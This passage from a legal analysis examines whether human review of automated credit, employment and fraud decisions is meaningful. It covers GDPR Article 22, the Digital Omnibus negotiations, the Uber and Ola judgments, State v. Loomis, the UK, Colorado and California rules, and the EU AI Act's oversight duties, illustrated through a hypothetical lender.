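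Contesting a decision and human intervention both depend on this kind of information. An officer who reopens a file without knowing what determined the score can only form a fresh opinion of the applicant, and may repeat the model's mistake by relying on the same wrong entry. The Court therefore read the right to an explanation as a means of exercising the rights in Article 22(3).

The explanation must also accurately describe how the model reached its estimate. A language model that drafts the lender's refusal letters could write letters that people find clear and considerate but that give the wrong reason. The underwriters who compared its drafts had no way to check whether the missed payment moved the estimate from 7 to 25 per cent, so the lender would have to test that separately by running the model that made the estimate with and without the missed payment.

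Agencies often answer requests like OQ's by invoking trade secrets. Under the Court's ruling, a company that considers the information protected must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. National law can't exclude access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

In 2025, Hamburg's data protection commissioner fined a financial company €492,000 for failing to adequately explain why its software had rejected credit card applications from several customers with good credit standing. The customers had asked for reasons. Because the company had refused the applications itself, the case did not depend on *SCHUFA*'s bolder reasoning about credit agencies.

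A weak reviewer before the decision can undermine this right too. Article 15(1)(h) guarantees information about the logic involved "at least" for decisions covered by Article 22. A lender may argue that an officer decided the case and that it therefore owes the applicant no such information. Without the lender's logs, the applicant would struggle to show that the officer merely followed the score.

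### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU laws on data, privacy and cybersecurity. The proposal replaced the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with a rule that a decision with significant effects "may be based solely on automated processing" only where one of the three existing exceptions applies.

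This change of form might have made little practical difference, since a rule that permits something only in three cases forbids it in all others. It could still have mattered in borderline disputes, because a court would no longer have started from an individual's right.

The change to the contract exception was more substantial. The Commission wanted the exception to apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise" than by automated means. The fact that 200 officers could do the work would then no longer count against the lender. Any lender has to assess an applicant before it signs a loan contract, so some credit decision is always necessary. Lenders would therefore nearly always qualify, and the small credit union with 40 applications a day might too.

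Member states' governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, resisted the change of form. In March 2026 EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed a leaked compromise that appeared to remove the changes to the article's structure (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The Council's explanatory note from April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), confirmed that the compromise kept the current article's prohibition with limited exemptions and its "rights-based nature".

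The same note shows that the governments accepted much of the Commission's other change. It describes a new recital under which automation can be necessary for a contract even if it is not the only way to take the decision. The fuller text in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), from May, adds that a controller should choose the less intrusive of several equally effective automated solutions. The comparison leaves out decisions made by humans. A recital can't override an article, but courts use recitals to interpret articles, as the CJEU did with recital 71 in *SCHUFA*. The change would make it much easier for lenders to avoid applicants' right, even though the wording of that right would stay the same.

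These drafts keep the safeguards. The June draft of the Council's mandate, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), repeats the rights to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision. It relaxes information duties for simple, low-risk relationships, such as that between a craftsman and a client, but keeps the duty to inform people about automated decisions.

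Another amendment, on requests for access to personal data, could also affect refused applicants. The Commission proposed letting companies reject these requests or charge for them if a person abuses the right of access "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A lender might have tried to use this against an applicant who wanted an explanation to help them get a loan. The Council of the EU would require the company to show that the person intended to abuse the right, which is safer for applicants who only want to know why the software rejected their application.

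The governments expected to settle their position in late June, but Germany and seven other states asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus*, an account by the industry association AAVIT. Ambassadors considered another compromise on 7 October but did not adopt it. They agreed the mandate on 21 October, the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) describes late changes concerning trade secrets and a report on the burden for small companies. If the June wording on Article 22 carried over into the mandate, the governments will defend the form of the prohibition and a looser test of necessity in the talks.

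The talks can't begin until the European Parliament has adopted a position. By 25 October it had not done so, and Rijo counted more than 1,000 amendments to the file. In March, national leaders had called for agreement on all such packages before the end of 2026, but this one now looks very unlikely to meet that deadline. Until the two institutions agree on a text, the present Article 22 applies, and a lender that relies on the contract exception still has to be ready to explain why its officers could not make the decision themselves.

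## How courts and newer statutes test whether a human really decided

A company that says a person made a decision may have to prove it. Uber has tried to do so in two Dutch courts. The first accepted Uber's description of its staff as proof, but the second did not.

### The Uber judgments

Four Uber drivers lost access to the company's driver app after Uber accused them of fraud. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the case, describes how Uber said it made these decisions. Software called ERAF used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud. Two members of Uber's operational risk team then made the final decision, under protocols that required them to examine other facts as well as the software's information. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the first judgment, the two had to agree. As described, this is a stronger check than the lender's review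 queue, where a single officer usually decides.

In March 2021, the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's account of the risk team because the drivers had not contested it. *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains that Dutch civil procedure treats an uncontested statement as proven. The court therefore found no solely automated decision. Gellert and colleagues thought this part of the case was clear-cut, because a whole team had taken the decisions.

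On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed, at least for three of the four drivers. Uber said that risk staff in Kraków had investigated every case by hand, but the court found no proof that this was "much more than a purely symbolic act". Several things were missing from Uber's evidence:

- Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, according to the passage that Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023) quotes. Worker Info Exchange brought the cases on the drivers' behalf.
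- The court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a driver after a first warning and a temporary block, and only then decided whether to make the block permanent, as WageIndicator's *April 2023* recounts.
- Nothing showed that Uber had contacted these three drivers or let them give their side.
- Uber had not explained how its employees affected the outcome.

The fourth driver lost. Uber had interviewed that driver in person before closing the account, which was enough to make real human intervention plausible. Uber described the same software, team and protocols for all four drivers, so the interview seems to have made the difference. It shows that the staff had information the software lacked, although it does not show that they were open to changing their minds. A loan officer leaves similar evidence by phoning an applicant about an odd payment, but almost none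 by just reading the file and clicking "confirm".

The Court of Appeal found that Uber had failed to show that the Kraków team did more than approve the software's suspicions without thinking. It did not find that the team had actually done this. In effect, Uber had to support its account of the review with evidence, which is reasonable because only Uber has the logs and the training records. The drawback is that a company whose staff worked carefully but kept poor records will lose. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* reproduces a statement in which Uber said it was disappointed that the court had not recognised its "meaningful human review" and stressed that the rulings concerned only a few drivers.

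The finding about the staff also determined who was entitled to an explanation. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary on the judgments, Metikoš (2023) notes that the court relied on the English and French versions of Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR to limit the right to information about an algorithm's logic to solely automated decisions. Metikoš thinks both versions also allow a broader reading, which the Austrian data protection authority adopted in 2020. Under the court's reading, three drivers were entitled to learn which factors the system considered and roughly how much weight each carried. The driver whom Uber had interviewed was not, although the same fraud software had flagged that driver.

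Uber and Ola, a competing taxi app, argued that explanations would reveal trade secrets and help fraudsters. Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers, reports that the court considered a complete refusal to explain disproportionate. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records that in October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for not complying, plus €4,000 for each further day.

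### Ola, and decisions that nobody reviewed

In the Ola case, the courts spent more time on whether the company's systems affected drivers seriously enough for Article 22 to apply. The district court found that only one did, a system that automatically fined drivers for rides it classified as invalid. The fines reduced what Ola owed drivers under their agreement. Gellert and colleagues believed this ruling was the first in Europe to recognise a right to an explanation under the GDPR.

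The Court of Appeal went further. According to Biber (2024) in *Between Humans and Machines*, the processes at Uber and Ola that the court treated as automated decisions included assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers and calculating "fraud probability scores". WageIndicator reports that Ola had wrongly refused the drivers' requests for information, which had to be complete enough for a driver to understand or challenge a decision.

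Human review is hard to imagine for some of these processes, such as matching a passenger with a driver in seconds, which leaves no time for two employees to agree. In *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a collective claim published by Rechtspraak, the claimant now argues that Uber's automatic fares and ride allocation breach Article 22 and that none of the article's exceptions applies. If the claim succeeds, hiring better reviewers would not help Uber much.

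In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for decisions made with no human reviewer. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator that worked on the case, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". The fine covers temporary blocks for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent blocks for low customer ratings. A news report carried by Euronext dates the events to between 2018 and 2022. Uber says that the fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026) reports that Uber is appealing, and that the authority also found it had failed to tell drivers about the automated decisions.

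The authority treated a temporary block as a decision in its own right, even if it lasted only until a person looked at the case, because a blocked driver can't earn. Holding a new loan application in the lender's queue probably has no comparable effect. But if the lender's software froze a customer's existing credit card on suspicion of fraud, the freeze might count as a solely automated decision, even if an officer handled the case carefully the next morning.

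### State v. Loomis and the weight a score may have

The Wisconsin Supreme Court was far more trusting of the human in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, which rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The trial judge referred to the scores and imposed a sentence that included six years in prison. Loomis argued that nobody could test the scores' accuracy because the company kept its method secret, and that a sentence should depend on the individual, not on group statistics.

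The court upheld the sentence. It ruled that judges may consider such a score as long as it isn't determinative. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. The report that contains the scores must also carry written warnings, including that the method is a trade secret, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had raised questions about its treatment of minority offenders.

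The trial judge had said afterwards that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and the higher court relied on the other factors that supported the sentence. Research on anchoring gives a reason to doubt even sincere statements of this kind, because a judge who has seen a score can't find out what sentence would have seemed right without it. The warnings call for caution but don't specify how much to discount the score. The permitted uses also overlap with the forbidden ones. A judge may use the score to consider whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community, but not to decide whether to send the offender to prison, and the two questions are hard to separate.

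A judge arguably deserves more trust than a risk team in Kraków, because a judge hears from the defendant, gives reasons in public and can be overturned on appeal. Still, *Loomis* requires no evidence about how the judge used the score, and it leaves the defendant to show that something went wrong. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, complained in a separate opinion that the court did not understand COMPAS well enough.

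An Italian court limited the machine's role in much broader terms. Software for placing teachers had sent thousands to the wrong posts. In September 2019 the administrative court of Lazio held that automation could have only "a merely auxiliary and instrumental role" in public decisions, as Biber recounts. This protects human judgement in principle, but like "not determinative", it gives little help when a person formally decided and the software's answer was the only option available.

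### The UK's Articles 22A to 22D

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its Article 22 with four new articles. The EU's version leaves the meaning of a solely automated decision to guidelines, but the UK's new Article 22A defines it as one that lacks "meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Credit scoring is profiling, so the more closely an officer follows the score, the harder it is to defend the officer's involvement as meaningful.

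The Act does not define what makes human involvement meaningful, but it requires that involvement to be part of taking the decision. An officer who hears an appeal a week later, for example, was not involved in the original refusal.

The other three articles set out what follows if no person was meaningfully involved:

- Article 22B restricts significant decisions based even partly on special category data, such as data about health or religion. They need either explicit consent or a contract or law combined with a substantial public interest. It also bars solely automated decisions that rely on a new legal basis called "recognised legitimate interests".
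- Article 22C, in force since 5 February 2026, requires safeguards for every significant decision that is solely automated. The person must receive information about the decision and be able to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it.
- Article 22D lets the government make regulations that declare particular kinds of case to have, or to lack, meaningful human involvement.

The EU prohibits significant automated decisions unless an exception applies, whereas the UK now permits most of those that use ordinary data if the safeguards are in place. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London's local councils, observes that organisations used to have an incentive to involve a person in order to escape the prohibition. That incentive has gone for most decisions. A British lender could automate all its refusals and keep a few officers for appeals,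 but it would have to be more careful with bank statements, which can reveal special category data.

The lender still has a smaller incentive to describe a quick confirmation as real judgement, because it does not owe the applicant the Article 22C safeguards if an officer was meaningfully involved. The Act also uses the word "meaningful" only for involvement before the decision. Article 22C provides for "human intervention" but sets no standard for its quality, even though an applicant refused by software depends entirely on that intervention.

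*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) applies the definition to two ways of handling a model's uncertain predictions. In selective abstention, the system withholds these predictions and a person decides the cases unaided. In selective friction, the person sees the predictions with a warning that they are uncertain. The paper finds that the Act does not make clear whether either approach meets the definition. With abstention, people may be meaningfully involved in the uncertain cases but approve the rest without scrutiny. Friction gives the reviewer more information, but an organisation could use the warnings to look compliant while its staff ignore them.

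Long-standing AI guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, fills part of the gap. It closely follows the EU Working Party's criteria of authority, competence and access to the data. The ICO also asks reviewers to check each recommendation actively and take other factors into account. Draft guidance on the new articles was due in autumn 2025, but Shoosmiths was still waiting for it in January 2026.

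Shoosmiths also points to a recent Austrian decision that offers a more practical list of controls. The court gave weight to them when it considered whether decisions were solely automated. The organisation trained its advisers to make independent assessments, and the advisers routinely scrutinised the results, kept records and discussed outcomes with the people concerned. Those people could also ask for an independent review. A lender could introduce most of these controls within a few months, and all of them leave evidence.

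Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights said in a report of 14 September 2026 that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The committee wants a reviewer who is informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer also needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. The report has no legal force. The committee used it to call for an AI bill, but the government's deadline for responding passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

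### What an official knew about the system

Public bodies in the UK are also subject to administrative law, which has its own test of whether an official decided properly. In the *Tameside* case of 1976, about a minister who had intervened in a council's plans for its schools, the House of Lords considered whether the minister had asked the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. Lawyers call this the duty to inquire. Samiul Huq argues that when an official relies on an algorithm, applying this duty means examining what the official knew about the system.

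Huq's argument covers a problem that the data protection tests mostly miss. Suppose a housing officer reads an applicant's entire file, spends half an hour on it and has full authority to depart from a risk score. The officer does not know that the score was built on data from another city and has never been checked locally. With that much time, information and authority, the officer would probably count as meaningfully involved under Article 22A. Under Huq's argument, the decision could still be unlawful because the officer never asked whether the score deserved any weight.

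This argument is limited because courts usually let the public body decide how much to inquire, and intervene only if no reasonable body could have thought it had enough information. The duty also doesn't bind private lenders. But English judges have already considered what an institution knew about its software, as well as whether a person reviewed the output. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached its equality duty by never checking whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex, even though officers reviewed the matches before acting on them.

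### Colorado's presumption about scores

Colorado has gone furthest in making the quality of human review a matter of evidence. Its law on automated decision-making technology, SB 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state's attorney general adopted detailed rules for it on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) explains how the rules apply to hiring.

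Suppose the lender is hiring a loan officer in Colorado and software scores the candidates. Under Rule 6.2, an output such as a score, rank or recommendation is "presumed to Materially Influence" the decision if the employer reviews it before or during the decision-making process. The state has to show only that the hiring manager saw the score, not that the manager relied on it.

The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided. The rules list several kinds:

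- The person independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the software's output.
- The person had the time reasonably necessary to do so.
- The person had the authority to carry out their own review.
- The person had expertise in the subject.
- The employer made a decision that was inconsistent with the output.

In a worked example in Rule 6.3, a manager looks at work samples, interviews every candidate and sees each one's score. The presumption still applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of that review. If the manager hires the first name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, the manager has no evidence to rebut it with.

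Under this approach, the *Loomis* judge would have to do more than say that the result would have been the same without the score. The judge would need to point to the other material and show that there was time to study it. The consequences of failing are milder, though, because the presumption determines whether the law covers the tool, not whether the employer discriminated or acted unlawfully.

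An employer that uses a covered tool must give a rejected candidate a disclosure within 30 days explaining the software's role, and must answer a request for more information within 15 days. If the candidate asks for a human to review the decision, the employer must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45. AI "may not assist" in the review. This unusual rule prevents an employer from handing the appeal to a second model, as some developers now do with approval prompts, and it should reduce anchoring if the reviewer also avoids looking at the first score.

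Decisions against the software, which are on the evidence list, show that reviewers can disagree with it, but an employer that wants such decisions on file might encourage them for their own sake. If the software is right 92 times in 100, most overrides made only for the record will be mistakes. Because the presumption depends on when the scores arrive, an employer might do better to have the manager choose a candidate before seeing any scores, and use the scores later only to check for patterns in its hiring. But if the manager can still change the choice after seeing the scores, they have arrived "during" the decision and the presumption presumably applies.

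The rules had not become final by early December. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, employers have 60 days to correct a violation, and rejected candidates gain no new right to sue. In a challenge brought by the AI company xAI, a court has also suspended enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules.

### California's two definitions

California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, covers people who already have a job. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) describes employers' main duties. An employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If it relies primarily on one, a human reviewer must corroborate the output with supporting information, such as managers' evaluations, personnel records, work samples or witness interviews. If the reviewer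 can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

On paper, the article argues, this is close to Amazon's defence in 2019. A lawyer for the company had written that its system automatically generated warnings and terminations over productivity "without input from supervisors". Around 300 full-time workers at one Baltimore warehouse, which employed about 2,500 people, had lost their jobs for inefficiency in just over a year. Amazon denied that it dismissed people automatically and said supervisors could override the process. SB 947 requires more than a power to override, which is only a capability, like the one in the EU Expert Group's definition of a human in the loop. Under the bill, a person has to act, because a mainly automated dismissal can't go ahead without corroboration.

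The duty's effect will depend on the source of the supporting information. Suppose the lender's software flags a loan officer in California for taking too long over each file. If the reviewer corroborates this with a personnel record made up of earlier warnings from the same software, the record adds no independent evidence. Reading a sample of the officer's files might show that the slow reviews were the careful ones. The word "primarily" will also cause disputes, since an employer that gives a score slightly less than primary weight seems to escape the duty.

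The dismissed worker must receive a notice that the employer relied mainly on an automated system and that a person corroborated the output. Penalties are up to $500 per violation, and workers can't sue under the Act. In 2025 the governor vetoed an earlier version, which would have required advance notice to workers about the systems.

California's privacy agency has a separate definition, in regulations under the state's consumer privacy law. These cover technology that replaces human decision-making or "substantially" replaces it, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. For human involvement to count, the reviewer must do three things:

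1. Know how to interpret and use the technology's output to make the decision.
2. Review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to making or changing the decision.
3. Have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with duties that include giving people notice before use and, in many cases, a chance to opt out. Lending decisions count as significant, but the underlying law exempts much of the financial data that lenders hold.

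Human review serves different purposes in the two Californian texts. If a business meets the privacy agency's three conditions, the rules on automated technology do not apply to its decision, much as Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply when a human is really involved. An employer that corroborates an output under SB 947 is still covered by the Act and has met one of its duties. The agency's rules give businesses a reason to claim that a person was heavily involved, while SB 947 gives them a reason to claim that the software's role was small.

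### Comparing the tests

The tests come from different areas of law, but most of their criteria fall under six headings. For each heading, the table gives a strict criterion and evidence the lender could keep.

| Element | A demanding version | Evidence the lender could keep |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Power to change the decision on the basis of one's own analysis (California's privacy rules) | Loans that officers approved against the score without a manager's consent |
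| Competence | Subject expertise (Colorado) and knowledge of how to interpret the output (California's privacy rules) | Training records and results on files with planted errors |
| Information | Substantial information other than the output (Colorado) | A log of the documents the officer opened and any calls to the applicant |
| Time | The time reasonably necessary for the review (Colorado) | Minutes spent on each file |
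| Independence | A view that the output has not simply shaped (the UK's Joint Committee) | A provisional decision recorded before the score appeared |
| Burden of proof | A presumption against the organisation (Colorado) | All of the above, collected before anyone complains |

Authority is the easiest requirement to meet on paper and to overrate. Uber's team could presumably have cleared a driver, and Amazon's supervisors could override the system. Hennis therefore suggests that reviewers should depart from the system's proposals often enough to prove that they can. But the right rate depends on how good the system is, and a low one may reflect an accurate model. Planting errors in the system's proposals gives better evidence, because it shows whether reviewers use their authority when they should.

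Competence includes knowledge of both the subject and the system, and a single reviewer may not have both. An experienced underwriter can read accounts but may not know that the model handles seafarers' incomes badly, and the engineer who knows this may never have assessed a loan. Colorado's list stresses the underwriter's kind of knowledge, while the warnings in *Loomis* and Huq's reading of *Tameside* are about the system. The lender could cover both by giving its officers a short note on the model's known weaknesses.

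Under several tests, it matters whether the reviewer used information from outside the software. The Amsterdam court went further by giving so much weight to an interview. The person affected often knows something that isn't in any file, such as why a payment was late. But contacting applicants takes time. If each call took ten minutes, 500 calls a day would take more than the combined working hours of the lender's ten officers.

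Human review that exists only on paper fails most visibly when reviewers have too little time. For the lender's reviewers, 29 seconds per application is plainly too little, and 9.6 minutes is probably enough. The 2.4 minutes they would have if the lender referred a fifth of its applications is harder to judge, since it may be enough for a salaried applicant with one bank account but far too little for a freelancer with four. "Reasonably necessary" lets the required time vary with the file, so the lender's average would not settle whether reviewers had enough time.

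The tests differ most on how independent of the score the human decision must be. Colorado's test examines the reviewer's work and accepts a decision that matches the score if the reviewer really analyzed the case, while the *SCHUFA* test turns on how strongly the outcome depends on the score. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) reads that judgment as covering decisions that rest decisively on an earlier automated one, even if the person responsible has formal and substantive power to decide. A loan officer who studies every file thoroughly and agrees with an excellent model 98 times in 100 should therefore fare well under Colorado's test. In the EU, the same record could suggest that the model is making the decisions. The lender would need to show that its officers reached their own view first, and its best evidence would be the cases in which they disagreed with the model.

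None of these tests directly measures whether reviewers improve decisions. The EDPS defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of a system's decisions, which is closer to what Green wants institutions to prove. Courts have reason to be cautious about adopting this definition, because a judge can establish from records what an officer read and for how long, but would need an experiment to find out whether the officer's judgement helped.

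The burden of proof may matter more in practice than the exact wording of any other element. The Uber drivers lost in 2021 because they did not contest the company's account of what its staff did, and three of them won in 2023 because the company could not support that account. A refused applicant cannot see the lender's logs and so cannot know whether the officer opened the bank statements. If the applicant has to prove that no real review took place, the lender is fairly safe with a name and a time stamp beside each refusal. A lender that has to prove the review was real needs a record, made at the time of the decision, of what the officer looked at, because few officers will remember one file among thousands.

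## Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires organisations to arrange human oversight of a high-risk system before they start using it. Courts and regulators usually wait for a complaint before they ask whether a person really made the decision.

### Which of the lender's systems are high-risk

A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be part of a product, such as certain lifts and medical devices, that falls under the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I and needs an outside safety assessment. Or its intended use may be listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, policing and access to essential services. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, shows that point 5(b) of Annex III covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish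 their credit score, so it covers the lender's scoring model.

Some of the lender's other software probably isn't high-risk. Point 5(b) excludes systems for detecting financial fraud, and that exclusion should cover the model that sorts bank statements into genuine, altered and unreadable ones. The language model that drafts refusal letters doesn't assess anyone's creditworthiness. But if the lender used AI to choose among candidates for a loan officer's job, or to monitor its officers' performance, that AI would be high-risk under the employment heading.

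Article 6(3) lets a provider treat an Annex III system as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The lender can't use this exception for its scoring model, because an Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk and credit scoring is profiling.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, argues that the exception is too generous to systems that don't profile people. One of its conditions covers software that looks for patterns in earlier human decisions and is not meant to replace or influence them without proper human review. People may defer to such software whatever its provider intended. The provider also decides for itself whether the exception applies, and no authority checks that decision before launch.

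### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Article 14(1) of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". An engineer who designs the loan officers' screen before launch is preparing for this oversight, which an officer carries out after launch by using the screen to examine a refusal.

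Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. It is especially important for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. It must also address foreseeable misuse, such as a manager using loan-default scores to screen job applicants. Protecting the lender's profits is not part of the aim, and loan officers who mainly stop bad loans do little to protect applicants from discriminatory refusals.

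Paragraph 3 requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider must build measures into the system, if technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A screen that hides the score until the officer has recorded a provisional decision is a built-in measure, and some providers may want to count human feedback in training as built-in oversight too. A limit of 50 files per officer per day is a measure for the deployer. The provider has to work out either kind of measure before the system goes into service. If the lender had bought its model from a software company, that company would have to specify the measures, perhaps without having seen a loan officer at work.

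Paragraph 4 lists five things that the people who oversee a system must be able to do.

| Point | Ability | At the lender |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults | Know that the model handles seafarers' incomes badly, and notice if refusals double overnight |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that seeing the score first can affect how one reads the file |
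| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know that a score of 12 per cent means about 12 defaults among 100 similar applicants |
| (d) | Disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system | Approve a loan that the model would refuse |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system safely | Halt automatic decisions so that applications wait for an officer |

These five points are abilities, which a person can have without using. Article 14 requires that someone can override the model "in any particular situation", but it doesn't require an officer to read all of the lender's 10,000 daily applications, or any fixed share of them. This requirement is close to the EU Expert Group's definition of a human in the loop as a capability to intervene. The Act also qualifies all five points with "as appropriate and proportionate". The lender could probably divide them between people, so that loan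 officers can override single decisions and the head of credit can stop the whole system.

Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, takes a stricter view. In a non-binding guide, it usually recommends that a person validate every action of a high-risk system, even when there are many actions (AESIA, 2025). It calls this human-in-the-loop. In what it calls human-on-the-loop, the system acts by itself and a person can reverse the action later. AESIA does not particularly recommend this for high-risk uses. To follow this advice, the lender would again need 200 officers instead of ten.

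Paragraph 5 is the only part of Article 14 that forbids a deployer from acting on a system's output until people have confirmed it. It applies to remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare the faces in a crowd with a database. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify a match. If each person wrongly confirms 20 per cent of false matches, both will confirm only 4 per cent when they judge independently, but 20 per cent when one simply follows the other.

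EU or national law can remove the two-person requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum on the grounds that it is disproportionate. That is a large exception, since a false match in these areas can lead to an arrest. The lender does not need two people when it checks an applicant's selfie against a passport photo, because Annex III excludes systems that only confirm people are who they claim to be.

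### The deployer's duties

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Unlike Colorado's rules, it doesn't mention time, but an officer with 29 seconds per file probably lacks the necessary support.

The lender must also follow the provider's instructions for use, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance meet the routine monitoring duty by complying with those rules. A lender may have to prove how an officer reached a decision, so it would be wise to keep the logs for longer than six months if data protection law allows.

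Deployers must tell people if a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them. This duty applies even if a loan officer has studied the file and made the decision themselves, in which case Article 22 of the GDPR would not apply.

Under Article 27, anyone who deploys a credit-scoring system must first assess its likely effect on fundamental rights. The assessment must describe how the deployer will implement human oversight, and the deployer must send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. This is a weaker version of Green's proposal that institutions justify their use of an algorithm in advance, because Article 27 doesn't require experimental evidence that the oversight works or make the deployer wait for approval.

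### Where the Act puts labelling

The underwriters' labelling of old applications comes under Article 10, on data and data governance, which lists annotation and labelling as data-preparation operations, along with cleaning, updating and aggregation. The provider must manage this work to suit the system's purpose. It must also state its assumptions about what the data measure, look for biases, and make the data as complete and free of errors as it can.

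The lender would therefore need to state that the label "unsound" records an underwriter's opinion rather than a default. It should check whether underwriters gave that label to freelancers more often than repayment records justified. If they did, it must take suitable steps to correct the bias.

Annex IV, which lists the contents of the technical documentation, covers labelling and oversight in separate points. Point 2(d) covers the training data, including where it came from and how people labelled it. Point 2(e) requires an assessment of the oversight measures needed under Article 14. In the lender's file, an auditor would find the underwriters' work under 2(d) and the loan officers' work under 2(e). Article 17, on quality management, also groups labelling with data collection, storage and filtering.

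The Act thus regulates the underwriters' work in some detail, but as a matter of data quality. Careful labelling helps the lender comply with Article 10, though the lender must separately show that people can oversee the model in use.

A loan officer's work can come under both Article 14 and Article 10. An officer who overturns a refusal is using the power that Article 14(4)(d) requires. If the engineer then adds the correction to the training data, Article 10 applies to it, including the duty to look for bias. That duty is especially relevant when a system's outputs influence its later inputs. Careless confirmations of the system's decisions are one source of such bias.

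### Application dates, standards and guidelines

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. It is separate from the proposal to amend Article 22 of the GDPR, which is still under negotiation. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), the amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. The new dates are:

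- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk under Annex III, including the lender's scoring model
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk under Annex I

A system already in service on the relevant date doesn't have to comply unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but private lenders have no final deadline. The lender's existing model could therefore stay outside Article 14 for years. It is unclear whether retraining it on new data every quarter would count as a significant change in design. Replacing it with a different kind of model probably would, which gives the lender a reason to keep the old one longer.

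The European Parliament and Council cited late technical standards and the late establishment of national authorities as reasons for the delay. Harmonised standards turn the Act's general requirements into technical specifications, and a provider that follows them is presumed to comply with the requirements they cover. The draft standard for human oversight, prEN 18229-1, also covers logging and transparency. In December 2025, AESIA described it as still under development. Until the standard is final, providers have to decide for themselves what "effectively" means in Article 14.

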